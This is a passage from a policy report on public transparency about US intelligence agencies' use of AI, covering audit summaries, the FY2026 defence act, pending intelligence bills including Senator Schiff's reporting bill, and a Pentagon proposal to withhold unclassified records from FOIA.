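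Unclassified summaries of audits would be the easiest to introduce, because inspectors general already write them. Just Security proposes requiring a summary whenever blacked-out passages make a document unintelligible. For example, the public summary of the 2022 evaluation of the NSA's AI could have included how many systems the inspectors examined and how many had complete test records, and later whether the agency had carried out the recommendations. None of this would help a surveillance target choose a language to evade detection.

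### What Congress and the Pentagon have done

Most of the recent legislation would inform Congress but not the public. The defence act of December 2025 requires intelligence agencies to have chief AI officers and track how well their AI performs, according to AGORA's summary, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602* (2025). The summary mentions no duty to publish the results. The tracking could still matter, because agencies must measure a miss rate before they can publish it.

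The intelligence bills for 2027 follow the same pattern. The House committee's version would create a chief AI officer for all the intelligence agencies (Federal News Network, *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill*, 2026). The Senate committee reported its version, *S. 4615* (U.S. Senate, 2026), in May. It includes five amendments by Senator Mark Kelly, which focus on showing Congress how intelligence agencies use AI, including in decisions that could kill people (Office of Senator Mark Kelly, *Kelly Secures AI Oversight Provisions in Annual Intelligence Bill*).

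A bill by Senator Adam Schiff would do more for the public. It covers any AI system with access to "unminimized" surveillance data, meaning messages that staff have not yet assessed under the privacy rules. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence would have 120 days to report on these systems to congressional committees and the surveillance court's presiding judges, and would also have to post an unclassified version online, according to PolicyRisk's *S. 4402*. The bill would probably cover a real version of the message-ranking model if its messages came from surveillance under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, but not if the agency had collected them abroad under other powers. Schiff introduced the bill on 27 April 2026, and the Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee (The Lobby News' *A bill to require a report on the use of artificial intelligence*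 (2026)). No later action is known.

In late June 2026 the Pentagon proposed a law that would let the defence secretary withhold some unclassified records from FOIA requests. According to the Reporters Committee's *Pentagon seeks extraordinary new power to evade transparency*, a record would have to be both "controlled unclassified information", a broad label for sensitive material, and national security information. The secretary would also have to determine in writing that the harm of release outweighed the public interest. Even without this power, the department took more than 260 days on average to answer complex requests last year and granted fewer than 17 per cent of requests in full.

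The Pentagon has a real argument for its proposed power to withhold unclassified records, because combining such records can expose a weakness, which is known as the mosaic effect. But CBS News's *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws* quotes Greg Williams of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, who says the label "controlled unclassified information" (CUI) is poorly defined. He says the general guidance when he was a contractor was "when in doubt, mark it as CUI". The NSA could gain little from the new power, since a 1959 law already lets it withhold unclassified records about its activities. The rest of the Pentagon could use it to withhold approval rules and test procedures, which are often unclassified and are among the safest safeguard information to publish.
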